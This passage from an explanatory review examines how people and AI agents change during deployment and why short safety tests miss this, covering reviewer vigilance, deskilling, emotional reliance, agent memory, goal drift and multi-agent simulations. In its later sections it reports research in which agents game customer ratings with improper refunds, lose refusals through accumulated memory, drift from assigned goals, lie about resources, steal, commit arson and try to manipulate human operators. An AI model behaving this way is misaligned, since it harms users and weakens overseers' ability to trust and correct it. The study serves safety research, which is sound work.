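An outside cap on reliance limits how much control a person can lose, much as fixing a slow variable at its worst level limits the harm from a filter. But Oberman's general bound is loose. With the 5% discount, capping reliance at 5% still gives a bound as large as everything the person could lose.

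Oberman deliberately keeps the proofs' assumptions simple. The person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway, and never uses the advice to make a different plan. The AI always finds the strategy that earns the most approval. The model leaves out loss of skill and changes in what the person wants.

Oberman measured none of the parameters, and the switch between 15 and 16 rounds depends on all of them. Flattery would be worthwhile in sessions as short as seven rounds if a flattering message built reliance twice as fast, but it wouldn't be worthwhile at any session length if the message built reliance half as fast.

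## Slow changes in the people who use and supervise AI

Oberman's model of an adviser and Jolakoski and colleagues' model of human thinking both depend on assumptions about how quickly people change. Other researchers have observed people approving an agent's actions, practising a skill or chatting with an AI companion.

Some of these studies are randomised, meaning that chance decides who gets which version of the AI. If the groups then differ by more than luck would explain, the AI caused the difference. In observational studies, people or hospitals choose the version themselves, and those choices may explain the result instead.

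### Approving an agent's actions

When Anthropic studied users of Claude Code, its programming agent, in late 2025 and early 2026, the agent asked for permission before each action unless the user turned on automatic approval. The study, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), compares people with different amounts of experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

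A one-session test would therefore overestimate how closely experienced users check an agent's individual actions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for people who had used it around ten times. Anthropic interprets this to mean that people stop approving every step and instead watch the work and intervene when something goes wrong. Whether supervision appears to fall or rise with experience therefore depends on whether a study counts only approvals, which decline, or only interruptions, which nearly double.

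These data are observational, and the most experienced users were unusual. The comparison covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before Anthropic published its results in February averaged about five a day. Such people may have liked automation from the start, and people who distrusted the agent may have stopped using it. Anthropic also points out that some users may simply have changed a default setting that didn't suit them, and that more interruptions could reflect harder tasks. Software is also easy to test, and people may hand over control more slowly in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

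According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), by June 2026 about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that approves some commands in advance. That share was still rising by about one percentage point a week.

### Warranted trust and lost vigilance

Checking an AI's work less can be sensible. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic staff's hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. If the agent had improved that much, the staff were right to intervene less, but Anthropic used Claude to judge which tasks had succeeded.

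An approval rate can't show whether trust is warranted, because even careful reviewers would approve nearly everything if nearly everything were harmless. Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many approve by reflex. But users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, so they still examine some of its proposals.

Measuring vigilance requires planting a danger and seeing who notices. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request. Approving it had no effect. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

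A test with a single request at the start would have overestimated the later catch rate more than threefold, at 17% instead of 5%. This error is less damaging than it sounds because the testers' miss rate was already high. It rose from 83% to 95%, far less than the 2.5-fold rise that cancels the filter's benefit in the invented example.

Anthropic published these figures to justify replacing manual approval with an automated check, so it had an interest in the result. The testers worked in an artificial environment where mistakes had no consequences for them. If the timing of the dangerous command wasn't randomized, the decline may also be partly due to differences between testers, since people who click quickly get through more requests and may have been careless from the beginning.

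The decline in vigilance happened within single sessions, and a night's sleep might reverse it. The evidence on months of use shows growing trust, but nobody has shown that Claude Code's users become less vigilant from month to month. To find out whether they do, Anthropic would have to plant commands repeatedly in the same people's ordinary work.

### Doctors after months with AI

Hospitals have kept better records of what happens to experts who work with an automated detector. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious areas on the screen.

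Short comparisons often favour AI. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* describes a Danish trial of 795 patients in which endoscopists found at least one adenoma in 59.1% of patients when they used AI and 46.6% when they didn't. Patients were only "quasi-randomized", but the difference is large.

In *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied how well endoscopists do without AI once they routinely use it for other patients. As the review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes, they compared unassisted colonoscopies by 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after AI was introduced. The detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 procedures to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

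If AI caused this decline, its overall effect depends on how often endoscopists use it. Suppose AI raises detection by 12.5 points when it is on, as in Denmark, and lowers it by 6 points when it is off, as in Poland. Detection then improves overall only if endoscopists use AI in more than about a third of procedures. Below that, detection falls overall, even though the short trial shows a gain. This is a rough calculation, since the two countries' patients differed.

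Such a decline could also distort a short trial. If the endoscopists in the comparison group already use AI with other patients, their unassisted detection rate may have fallen before the trial begins, which would make the AI look more helpful than it is.

But the Polish study wasn't randomised, and three months is short enough that the season, a different mix of patients or an unrelated trend could explain the fall. Contrary evidence has since appeared.

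Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies between November 2021 and June 2025. Each worked without AI, then with it, then without it again. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies that found a polyp (a growth on the bowel lining) of at least 5 mm:

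| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced group did better while the AI was on. After it was removed, they did about as well as before they had used it, adjusting for differences between patients. A one-session test would have correctly shown the immediate benefit, but a tester who took that benefit for lasting skill would have been wrong. The experienced group showed no significant change in either phase. These results conflict with the Danish trial, where only experts improved significantly.

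Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the Polish one because they measured skill after the endoscopists had stopped using AI, whereas Budzyń and colleagues measured it while AI was still in regular use. The loss might therefore be real but temporary. An earlier study found that people move their eyes less across the screen when AI is on. This habit could carry over to procedures without AI and fade once AI is removed.

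The Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss, however. It wasn't randomised either, and its estimate for the experienced group is uncertain enough to allow a fall of about five percentage points, close to the Polish figure. Three of the inexperienced endoscopists did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. That phase began long after the first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill. The same problem affects a study by Okumura and colleagues, cited by Pedersen and colleagues, that followed endoscopists for three years and found no decline in their unassisted detection.

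### Learning less in the first place

Experts could lose skills by relying on AI, and beginners may never acquire them. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this second possibility with 52 programmers, mostly junior engineers, who were learning Trio, a code library that none of them knew. They randomly chose which participants could use an AI assistant, while the rest had only the documentation and web search. Everyone then took a quiz on the parts of Trio they had used.

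The AI group took about 23 minutes over the tasks and the other group about 25, according to The Decoder, a difference that could easily be chance. But Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows* reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. Someone who only timed the tasks would have judged the groups equal or the AI group slightly ahead, and would have missed its lower quiz scores.

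Measuring a second outcome revealed the reversal, which took less than half an hour of coding to appear. A tester can therefore look for some long-term problems without waiting for them to develop. The experiment can't show whether the AI group would have caught up after a month with Trio or fallen further behind.

The AI group did particularly badly at debugging, which is much of what a person supervising a programming agent has to do. Anthropic, whose researchers ran the trial, finds this concerning because people will still need to catch errors and oversee AI in high-stakes work.

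How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. InfoQ (2026) reports that participants who asked it conceptual questions scored 65% or higher, while those who had it write the code scored below 40%. But the participants chose how to use it, and better programmers may have been more likely to ask conceptual questions.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) has the same problem. In its experiment, people solved logic puzzles without AI, practised with AI available on request, then solved more puzzles without it. People asked for help more often when access was easier, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone. However, they may have asked because they were already struggling.

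The evidence over longer periods is only observational. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) follows 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, and measures a pattern in their practice records that suggests AI use. A stronger pattern was associated with slower growth in skill among ordinary users, but not among users on the rosters of two elite competitions. Among people who joined in the AI era and reached one of those competitions, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with better performance without AI.

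These elite programmers may use AI to practise more effectively, while others use it to avoid practising. The difference could also come from selection, because people who let AI do their practice are less likely to qualify. Either way, an average over all users could hide losses for some and gains for others.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better long-term evidence is scarce. Controlled experiments measure learning, but only in small groups, while AI companies' usage data cover huge numbers of people but don't record whether they learned anything. The paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning on a large scale.

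### Emotional reliance

The best evidence on slow change concerns people's feelings about chatbots. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to versions of Llama-3.1-70B whose internal activity had been adjusted to make them more or less "relationship-seeking". The most relationship-seeking version joked, claimed to have feelings and disclosed things about itself, while the least was cold and formal. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

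In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging, on a scale of 0 to 100, than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session, the lead had shrunk to 4 points because people had tired of the relationship-seeking versions and grown to like the others more. A one-session test would have given the same ranking but a lead almost three times as large. If both trends had continued at the same pace, the relationship-avoiding versions would have taken the lead after about 11 more sessions, though such trends often level off.

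People were also randomly assigned to discuss either personal and emotional matters or government policy, and the ranking of these topics did change. Emotional conversations started out 2.6 points more engaging, but this lead shrank by 0.22 points per session, so on the fitted trend they fell behind at about session 13. The reversal was small, and the two topics were about equally engaging over the whole month.

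A developer that trains its models on people's reactions to single conversations would therefore overvalue warmth and fail to notice users becoming attached. Over the month, participants with relationship-seeking versions reported more sadness when conversations ended and a stronger wish for future AI companionship, each by about 6 points. Their mood improved more during conversations, but this benefit shrank over the weeks, and their emotional health at the end was no better. A tester who measured mood after one conversation would have found a benefit, but the month-long trial found no lasting benefit.

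To see what repetition adds, Kirk and colleagues gave another 1,506 people just one conversation and questioned them a month later:

| Effect of relationship-seeking AI, in points out of 100 | After a month of sessions | A month after one session |
|---|---|---|
| Wish for AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +1.3 (not significant) |
| Belief that AI is conscious | +4.9 | +0.9 (not significant) |

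Each column comes from a randomised comparison, but people were not randomly assigned to the different studies. The right-hand column also shows the effect that remained after a month, which may be smaller than the effect immediately after the conversation.

The evidence that attachment keeps growing is weaker than the evidence that relationship-seeking AI causes it. Sadness at the end of conversations rose by about 2 points a week for everyone, and only slightly faster with relationship-seeking versions (p = 0.045). Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so it may have been a reaction to the study ending. Participants also felt less understood by the AI over time, which doesn't suggest a deepening relationship.

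Here too, individuals differed from the average, and about 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. Kirk and colleagues estimate that for every 23 people who get a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person shows this pattern. Attachment was strongest at moderate warmth, so a test that compared only the coldest and warmest versions would understate the effect of warmth on attachment. The typical model released in 2025 was already more than halfway from the unmodified Llama to that moderate level.

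Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report another four-week randomised trial in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. In it, 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, either by typing or by speaking to a version with a neutral or an engaging voice. Among people who spent the same time with it each day, those who used a voice version ended up slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent than those who typed. The difference in dependence between the engaging voice and text was 0.11 on a scale of 1 to 5.

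That comparison holds daily use constant, although the voice affected use. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text, and heavier users were lonelier and more dependent. If longer use causes dependence, the comparison leaves out the harm the engaging voice does by increasing use. A prescribed test that holds the reviewer's vigilance constant has the same kind of omission.

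It is unknown whether longer use causes dependence, because participants chose how long to talk and lonely people may talk more. The advantages of voice were also weaker among heavy users, but this compares different people, so it doesn't show that the advantages faded over the weeks. Fang and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness during the trial could be seasonal. They first measured dependence after a week of use, so there is no result from a single session to compare with the final one.

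The two trials also seem to disagree about personal conversations. Fang and colleagues found slightly less dependence among people who discussed personal topics than among those who chose their own topics. Kirk and colleagues found more reliance among people who discussed emotional topics than among those who discussed policy, and the gap grew from 7 points in the first week to 10 in the fourth. The comparison groups differ, so both findings could be right, but neither shows that personal conversation is harmful or harmless in general.

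### Human change and the pace of releases

Most of the changes researchers have measured in people happen within about three months, the gap between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2, so a company can't assume its users and reviewers will stay the same until the next model arrives.

A tester can capture a decline within one session by running a full session. Changes over weeks or months are harder to deal with because they take about as long as the time between one model and the next. People may also bring old habits to a new model. Fang and colleagues found greater dependence among participants who had used companion chatbots before, though these people may already have been more prone to dependence.

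The timescales below partly reflect how long each study ran. Neither of the randomised trials of chatbot use lasted longer than four weeks, so they couldn't have detected a change that takes a year.

| Process | Observed timescale | Strength of evidence | Compared with three months between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers miss more dangerous commands | One session, after 50 or more requests | Moderate: many testers and planted dangers, but an artificial setting and an interested company | Much faster |
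| Users approve more actions automatically | Hundreds of sessions, within five months | Good that experienced users do it, weak on why and on whether it causes harm; observational | Similar |
| Experts detect less without AI | Three months before and after AI arrived | Weak: one observational study, with two others finding no decline | Similar |
| Beginners learn less of a new skill | Under half an hour of coding | Moderate: randomised but small, with no follow-up | Much faster, but nobody knows how long it lasts |
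| Warm chatbots lose some of their appeal | 20 sessions over four weeks | Strong: large randomised trial | Faster |
| Warm chatbots increase attachment | Four weeks | Strong that they increase it, weaker that it keeps growing; randomised | Faster, but nobody knows how long it lasts |
| Heavy chatbot users become lonelier and more dependent | Four weeks | Weak on cause: participants chose how much to use the chatbot | Faster, if use is the cause |

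## Slow changes in AI agents and groups of agents

An AI agent can also change while it is in use. Developers usually fix a model's *weights*, the numbers set during training, before release. But an agent also includes the text, notes and programs that the model works with, and these keep changing after release. A test that starts every run with an empty memory holds a slow variable fixed, just as a test with a fresh reviewer does.

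### Changes without new training

An agent whose weights stay the same can still change in several ways:

- Its *context*, the text that the model reads before each action, fills up with earlier actions and their results.
- It saves notes in a *memory* and looks them up in later tasks.
- It writes *tools*, such as small programs, and uses them again.
- It reads the work of other agents, including their mistakes.

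Context often disappears at the end of a session, while a memory or a tool can last for months. *The Horizon Gap* (2026) points out that a model that can read very long texts may still have no long-term memory, because every session starts with nothing from earlier ones. Running one very long session therefore tests the effect of context, but not necessarily that of memory.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write the changeable parts of an agent as θ = (M, *mem*, T, W), which stand for its model, memory, tools and workflow (the way it organises its steps). After each task, the agent's record of what it did, τ, and the feedback it received, *r*, can change any of these parts:

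θ′ = *f*(θ, τ, *r*).

A safety test measures the agent at one value of θ. If *f* changes only the memory and the tools, the company still uses the model that passed the test, but the agent is different.

### When the weights change too

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because the weights are frozen, testers examine the same model that users get, and the result stays valid until the next version. With *continual learning*, the model keeps updating its weights as people use it.

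The essay's invented example is CodeBot, a coding assistant that refuses to write malware when testers ask. After its release, some users object to refusals and say, often truthfully, that they are security professionals. If CodeBot learns from whatever satisfies users, it will learn that people who object usually have good reasons, and it will refuse less often. Six months later, the test report no longer matches CodeBot's behavior, even though nobody attacked it.

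Changes to weights are harder to undo than changes to memory, because a company can delete a harmful note from memory but has no reliable way to remove a single harmful behavior from the weights. New learning can also overwrite the model's safety training, which is stored in the same weights. Repeating the test might not help if the model also learns from the test. A tester could avoid this by testing a frozen copy, but would have to keep making new copies as the model changed.

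The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative suggests limiting how far a model may change from its tested state and retesting it automatically if it exceeds that limit. Developers could also log what the model learns, or keep the parts responsible for safety separate from the parts that learn. The initiative considers none of these ideas fully developed. In January 2026 it wrote that continual learning was not yet used at scale in the leading models.

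Some evidence suggests that learning can erode safety training. Shao and colleagues had two small models train themselves for 200 steps on coding tasks they had invented, and tested their safety every ten steps. The share of safe responses gradually fell. In related models, safety declined even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. Extra safety training afterwards raised one model's share of safe responses only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its level before the self-training. However, these models learned from their own exercises, not from users who objected to refusals, so the experiment supports the worry about forgetting more than it supports the CodeBot story.

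### What an agent remembers

Memory alone can make an agent much less likely to refuse harmful requests. Shao and colleagues took a coding agent that refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. They had it work through ordinary programming problems for three rounds and summarise the strategies it had learned. With those summaries in its context, it refused only 54.4% of the harmful requests. The share of requests for which it produced the harmful code rose less, from 0.6% to 20.6%, because it neither refused nor succeeded in a quarter of cases.

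The weights were identical before and after, so retesting the model alone would have missed the change. Retesting the agent with its memory revealed it, and a short test was enough as long as it came after the agent had done some work. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) turns this into a method. The researchers save copies of an agent's memory after different amounts of harmless work, then give the agent the same test tasks with each copy, without letting it save anything new. If its behaviour differs between copies, the accumulated memory is the likely cause.

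The change can also be sudden. In another experiment by Shao and colleagues, a simulated customer-service agent remembered its past conversations and the ratings it received. The researchers ran it for 100 rounds and tested it with ten queries after every ten rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund shortly before and received a high rating, and it then treated refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

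A tester who stopped at round 50 would have seen no warning. The earlier method of calculating how long a test result stays valid needs a limit on how fast the slow variable can get worse, and such a limit is of little use if one conversation can change the agent's behaviour. The exact round means little, though, because it depended on when an unreasonable customer happened to appear.

Shao and colleagues also wrote 40 cases in which an agent's memory linked good feedback to a bad habit. In one, a medical agent that had learned to reassure people told a user who had been shot to try deep breathing. Leading models followed the bad habit in more than 60% of cases, and never behaved unsafely without the memories. The researchers wrote the memories to encourage the bad habits, so the results show that this can happen but don't measure how often it does. Telling the agents to treat memories as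 references and decide for themselves reduced the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%.

Tools that agents write for themselves carry a similar risk. Agents built on eight models first wrote a tool for a harmless task, such as unpacking a compressed file, then faced a similar task where the file might be malicious. On average, they acted unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. Some of these failures may be due to ordinary bad programming, since an agent that wrote a new tool for the second task could make the same mistake.

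Other results suggest smaller or slower changes. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), the success rate of attacks on an agent rose slightly, from an already high rate of about 52% to just over 55%, after the agent saved its experience from more than 800 steps of harmless web tasks. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) cites a simulation by Lam and colleagues in which agents diverged significantly after about 1,000 interactions. The survey treats this number as an order-of-magnitude estimate, because real agents may meet more or less varied inputs than simulated ones.

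### Keeping to a goal

*Goal drift* is an agent's tendency to move away from the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this in a simulated investment firm. For example, they told an agent to maximise profits, then showed it news and emails in favour of putting emissions first. All four models drifted to some degree. The best agent kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, and more forceful instructions reduced drift in every model.

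Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the test with newer models. They measured drift as

GD = 0.5 − 0.5(S − C) / B,

where S is the money in stocks that fit the goal, C is the money in stocks that fit the competing goal, and B is the total budget. If an agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks and 20% into the wrong ones, GD is 0.2. Over 30 steps, the newer models stayed at or very near zero.

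The newer models' good scores in that test depended on a clean start. Menon and colleagues also had each new model take over a run in which GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, had already drifted. Several of the new models kept drifting. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a harder version. When a company replaces an agent's model halfway through a long project, the new model doesn't get a clean start.

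Even this finding depends on the simulation. When Menon and colleagues ran a similar takeover in a simulated hospital emergency room, where the agent put a queue of patients in order, only one model drifted noticeably. They suspect this was because the task was simpler, but the run length and the goals also differed.

Agents can drift towards better behaviour as well as worse. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave coding agents a rule to follow over 12 tasks, in code whose comments contained arguments against the rule. When the rule was to skip a security check to save time, GPT-5 mini drifted towards security, and by the ninth task it was breaking the rule in every run. However, an attacker could exploit this drift by inventing security concerns, and another model, Grok Code Fast 1, drifted away from protecting users'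 privacy. The agents met more of these comments as they worked, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of a longer run from that of more pressure.

Memory can also prevent drift. In *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026), an agent playing puzzle games kept to its plans when its software stored its commitments outside the model. Without the store, it abandoned its plans in both runs where the researchers could measure this. Two runs is a very small sample, but a company that wiped its agents' memories to remove bad habits might also remove the commitments that keep them to their plans.

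In a group, each agent has its own part of the job and may prioritize that part over the shared task. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that check others' work and reject correct answers because they were told to accept only what is beyond doubt. If the checker were tested for caution on its own, it might score highly for the same behaviour.

### Five worlds with ten agents each

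*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), the most ambitious test of groups so far, left agents alone together for about two weeks in a simulated town with more than 40 locations, including a library, a police station and a town hall. Agents could talk, keep diaries, publish articles, form relationships and propose laws, which needed 70% support to pass. They had to earn credits to recharge their energy, and they died if it ran out.

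The researchers ran five worlds for 15 days each. Four worlds each used a different model for all ten agents, and the fifth mixed those four models. Every world had the same map, starting credits, tools, rules, ten roles, and weather and news schedules. Each agent began with an empty memory. The rules banned theft, violence and arson, but the software allowed all three.

The crime figures below come from Emergence AI's web page, *Emergence World*, and most of the rest comes from the paper. Crimes are successful punches, thefts and arson attacks.

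| World | Alive at the end | Crimes | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 of 10 | 0 | Agents cast 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% of them in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 of 10 | 683 | Crime continued to the end, and agents shared elaborate stories with no basis in the world |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 of 10 | 183 | Retaliation began within hours, and everyone was dead in about four days |
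| GPT-5-mini | 0 of 10 | 2 | Nobody voted, and all died within seven days after failing to look after themselves |
| All four models | 3 of 10 | 352 | Agents voted more than in any other world but agreed less |

The paper's breakdown of the mixed world gives 237 crimes, not 352, so the exact counts deserve little weight. The differences between worlds are much larger than this discrepancy.

A world with little crime could still go badly. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes, but they all died. The Claude agents committed none, but they told the most confirmed lies. In 18 cases, an agent begged for credits and claimed to have none when the records showed it had some. Akkil and colleagues had a model search for such lies and then checked its findings against the records. The check mattered because the model had also labelled true accusations of theft as lies.

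### How agents behaved in mixed company

Akkil and colleagues conclude that an agent's safety depends partly on the agents around it. Their best-known example is Kade, a Claude agent. In the all-Claude world, Kade took 1,826 actions and broke no rules. In the mixed world, a Gemini agent called Flora burned down Kade's home twice. On day 10, Kade threatened Flora and stole credits from her twice. The other Claude agent in that world, Lovely, never broke a rule.

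Emergence AI presents this as a sign that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers, but three acts by one agent in one dispute are weak evidence for that. Kade took 4,122 actions in the mixed world. At the same rate, it would have broken about 1.3 rules on average in the all-Claude world, with roughly a one-in-four chance of breaking none. The other nine agents in the all-Claude world committed no crimes either, which makes luck a less likely explanation for the difference. But Kade was retaliating against an arsonist, which doesn't show that it had adopted the arsonist's norms.

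The change in Grok was much larger. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in the Grok-only world and in 0.4% in the mixed world. Calmer neighbours may have given them less to retaliate against, but their roles also differed. In its own world, Grok played all ten roles, including a "conflict mediator" whose instructions recommended physical confrontations. In the mixed world it played only three, and a Gemini agent was the mediator. Comparing the same three roles in both worlds would show how much of the fall came from the other agents.

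An agent's role doesn't fully explain how often it breaks the rules. The agent in Kade's role broke them in 3.6% of its actions when it ran on Grok among other Grok agents, compared with 0.07% when it ran on Claude in the mixed world. Both the model and the neighbours differed, so this comparison can't separate their effects.

Crime in the mixed world rose steeply and then levelled off. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have developed some restraint. A simpler possibility is that few agents were left to commit crimes, since the company's web page reports that seven of the ten had died by the time the count levelled off.

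### What a shorter test would have shown

Akkil and colleagues argue that short tests can't reveal outcomes like these. They didn't run any short tests, but their daily logs give some idea of what one would have found. On the first date, an automated classifier flagged 51 actions as violations in the Grok world, 14 in the Gemini world, 5 in the mixed world and none in the other two. These counts include failed attempts and some false alarms, but a one-day test would still have separated the three violent worlds from the two peaceful ones.

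At the end of the first day, the GPT-5-mini world looked as safe as the Claude world, but a week later all of its agents were dead. A test that ended after one day would have missed the deaths.

The paper also claims that the worlds had visibly diverged within the first week and that their overall fates were essentially fixed by then. If so, a seven-day test would have been nearly as informative as a 15-day one, which partly supports people who defend shorter tests. But it would still have been a coupled test, and the claim comes from looking back at finished runs, not from forecasts made on day 7 and checked on day 15. Two of the worlds had also ended by day 7, so nothing was left to predict in them.

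The logs contain a better argument for the second week. All 29 of the classifier's flags in the Claude world came after day nine. Eighteen were confirmed lies, and the other 11 concerned experiments in which agents agreed to spread false claims. Kade's retaliation in the mixed world came on day 10. A one-week study would have reported that Claude agents neither lied about their credits nor retaliated. The first week may therefore have been enough to predict which worlds would survive, but not how honest their agents would be.

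The 29 flags came from only about six episodes, because a lie told to five agents counts as five flags. Another run might have had its first episode on day 3, or had none.

### A long simulation also needs checking

According to the study's limitations section, the published results come from one representative run per world. The researchers ran each configuration "several times" and report that the broad outcome was the same each time, but they don't give the number of runs or the results of the others. The strength of this evidence depends on how many runs there were. Suppose "several" means three, and each world had an even chance of surviving or collapsing, whatever its model. Each world would then have a one in four chance of repeating its outcome in every run, and the chance that all five would do so is about 1 in 1,000. Three consistent runs would therefore be good evidence that the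 model affects survival, though they wouldn't show that the lies always start in the second week.

The simulated world also rewards some of the behaviour that the study counts as crime. Agents need "Influence", and their instructions list punching and intimidating others as ways to get it, while also stating that violence is criminal. Stealing brings in credits, which agents need to stay alive. One role is instructed to take what it can and to trade secrets. These incentives didn't force agents to commit crimes, as the Claude world shows, and agents could also gain Influence by writing articles or hugging people. But an office assistant isn't rewarded for violence, so the crime rates can't be applied to offices.

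The agents may also have treated the town as a game. They were told in their instructions that they lived in "Emergence World", and Emergence AI reports that some explored the limits of the simulation and tried to manipulate its human operators. Akkil and colleagues say that they make no causal claims about the models and don't intend to rank them. They used cheaper models, not each company's best. They also work for Emergence AI, which builds software for running groups of agents and argues that future agents will need formally verified safeguards. The company may therefore benefit if people conclude that testing a model by itself isn't enough.

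Many of these faults could occur in any long simulation. As with the simulated reviewer who became 5% less careful after every quiet week, the designer has to choose how things change and may choose wrongly. In Emergence World, those choices include how fast energy runs out and what earns Influence.

Simulated people raise the same problem. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) compared agents with human participants in nine psychological tasks. The agents fell within the expected human range on 53% of the measured features of behaviour without memory, but on only 34% to 47% with it. Memory helped them learn from past results, as people do, but it also made them repeat earlier decisions more than people do. If a tester used such agents to play an office's reviewers for six months, the agents might form habits that real reviewers wouldn't. Because memory makes the simulation look more realistic, the tester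 could easily trust it more even though it had become less accurate.

Designers can check some of this within the simulation. They could run Emergence World again with no Influence for violence, or give Flora's role to Claude, and see which results still hold. But a result that holds after every such change could still depend on something all the versions share, such as agents that know they live in an invented town. To find out, designers would have to simulate a group of agents that a company already uses, predict a count for the next month, such as how many times one agent will use another's password, and compare it with the actual count.

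## Interventions that companies and states react to

Some safety interventions affect a whole industry. For example, researchers may publish a method that makes every developer's models safer, a company may promise to pause, or a government may require audits. Companies and governments employ people to work out how to respond to such interventions, but analyses often assume that competitors carry on as before.

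### Safer systems and faster development

Let *a* be the danger per unit of speed, and let *s* be the speed at which companies develop and release more capable models. Risk is then

R = *a* × *s*.

A new safety method lowers *a*, but companies may respond by going faster, which raises *s*. If *a* falls by 1% and *s* rises by *k*%, risk changes by about (*k* − 1)%, so it falls only when *k* is below 1.

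Suppose a method halves *a*. If *k* is 0.5, companies speed up by a factor of 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and risk falls to 0.5 × 1.41 ≈ 0.71 of its old level. This is a 29% cut, compared with the 50% cut predicted by an analysis that holds speed fixed. If *k* is 1.5, companies speed up by a factor of 2.83 and risk rises by 41%, so the safety method does net harm.

People sometimes respond to a safety measure by taking more risks, which economists call risk compensation. According to *Notes on risk compensation*, Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefit of safer cars by driving more dangerously, and the evidence for a large effect is apparently strongest in NASCAR racing. An AI company might likewise release a more capable model because better training has made it more reliable.

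The post models a single AI lab, in which the danger is capability divided by the amount of safety work. Doubling the safety work therefore halves *a*. If the lab considers life without AI no better than a catastrophe, it responds by doubling capability, and the chance of survival stays the same. If it considers life without AI better than a catastrophe, which the post takes to be more typical, it more than doubles capability, and the chance of survival falls. At the extreme, a lab with almost no safety work would build nothing and cause no accidents. Similarly, if planes were still as dangerous as the Wright brothers' prototypes, there would be fewer crashes because nobody would fly.

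That result depends on the assumption that the gains from extra capability are unlimited. In aviation the gains are limited, since flying recklessly would save passengers little more than a few minutes. Once planes were safe enough for wide use, further safety work greatly reduced crashes per flight. A racing driver, by contrast, can win by going slightly faster. The post leaves open whether AI development is more like aviation or racing.

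Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a model in which several companies trade safety for performance. Competition can wipe out the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, unless the companies are already near the highest performance they can reach. In that case they have no room to speed up, so any safety improvement reduces risk. Small improvements may therefore help most when companies are careless to begin with. Modeling Cooperation considers a net increase in risk highly unlikely in practice, because it would require two restrictive assumptions about the technology and about who wins. The two analyses differ on how easily *k* exceeds 1, and neither measures it for real AI companies.

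### A race for one prize

A company may also cut precautions because its rivals do. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of precaution *q* from 0 (none) to 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *q* wins. Its AI succeeds with probability *q* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *q*.

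Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. When *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

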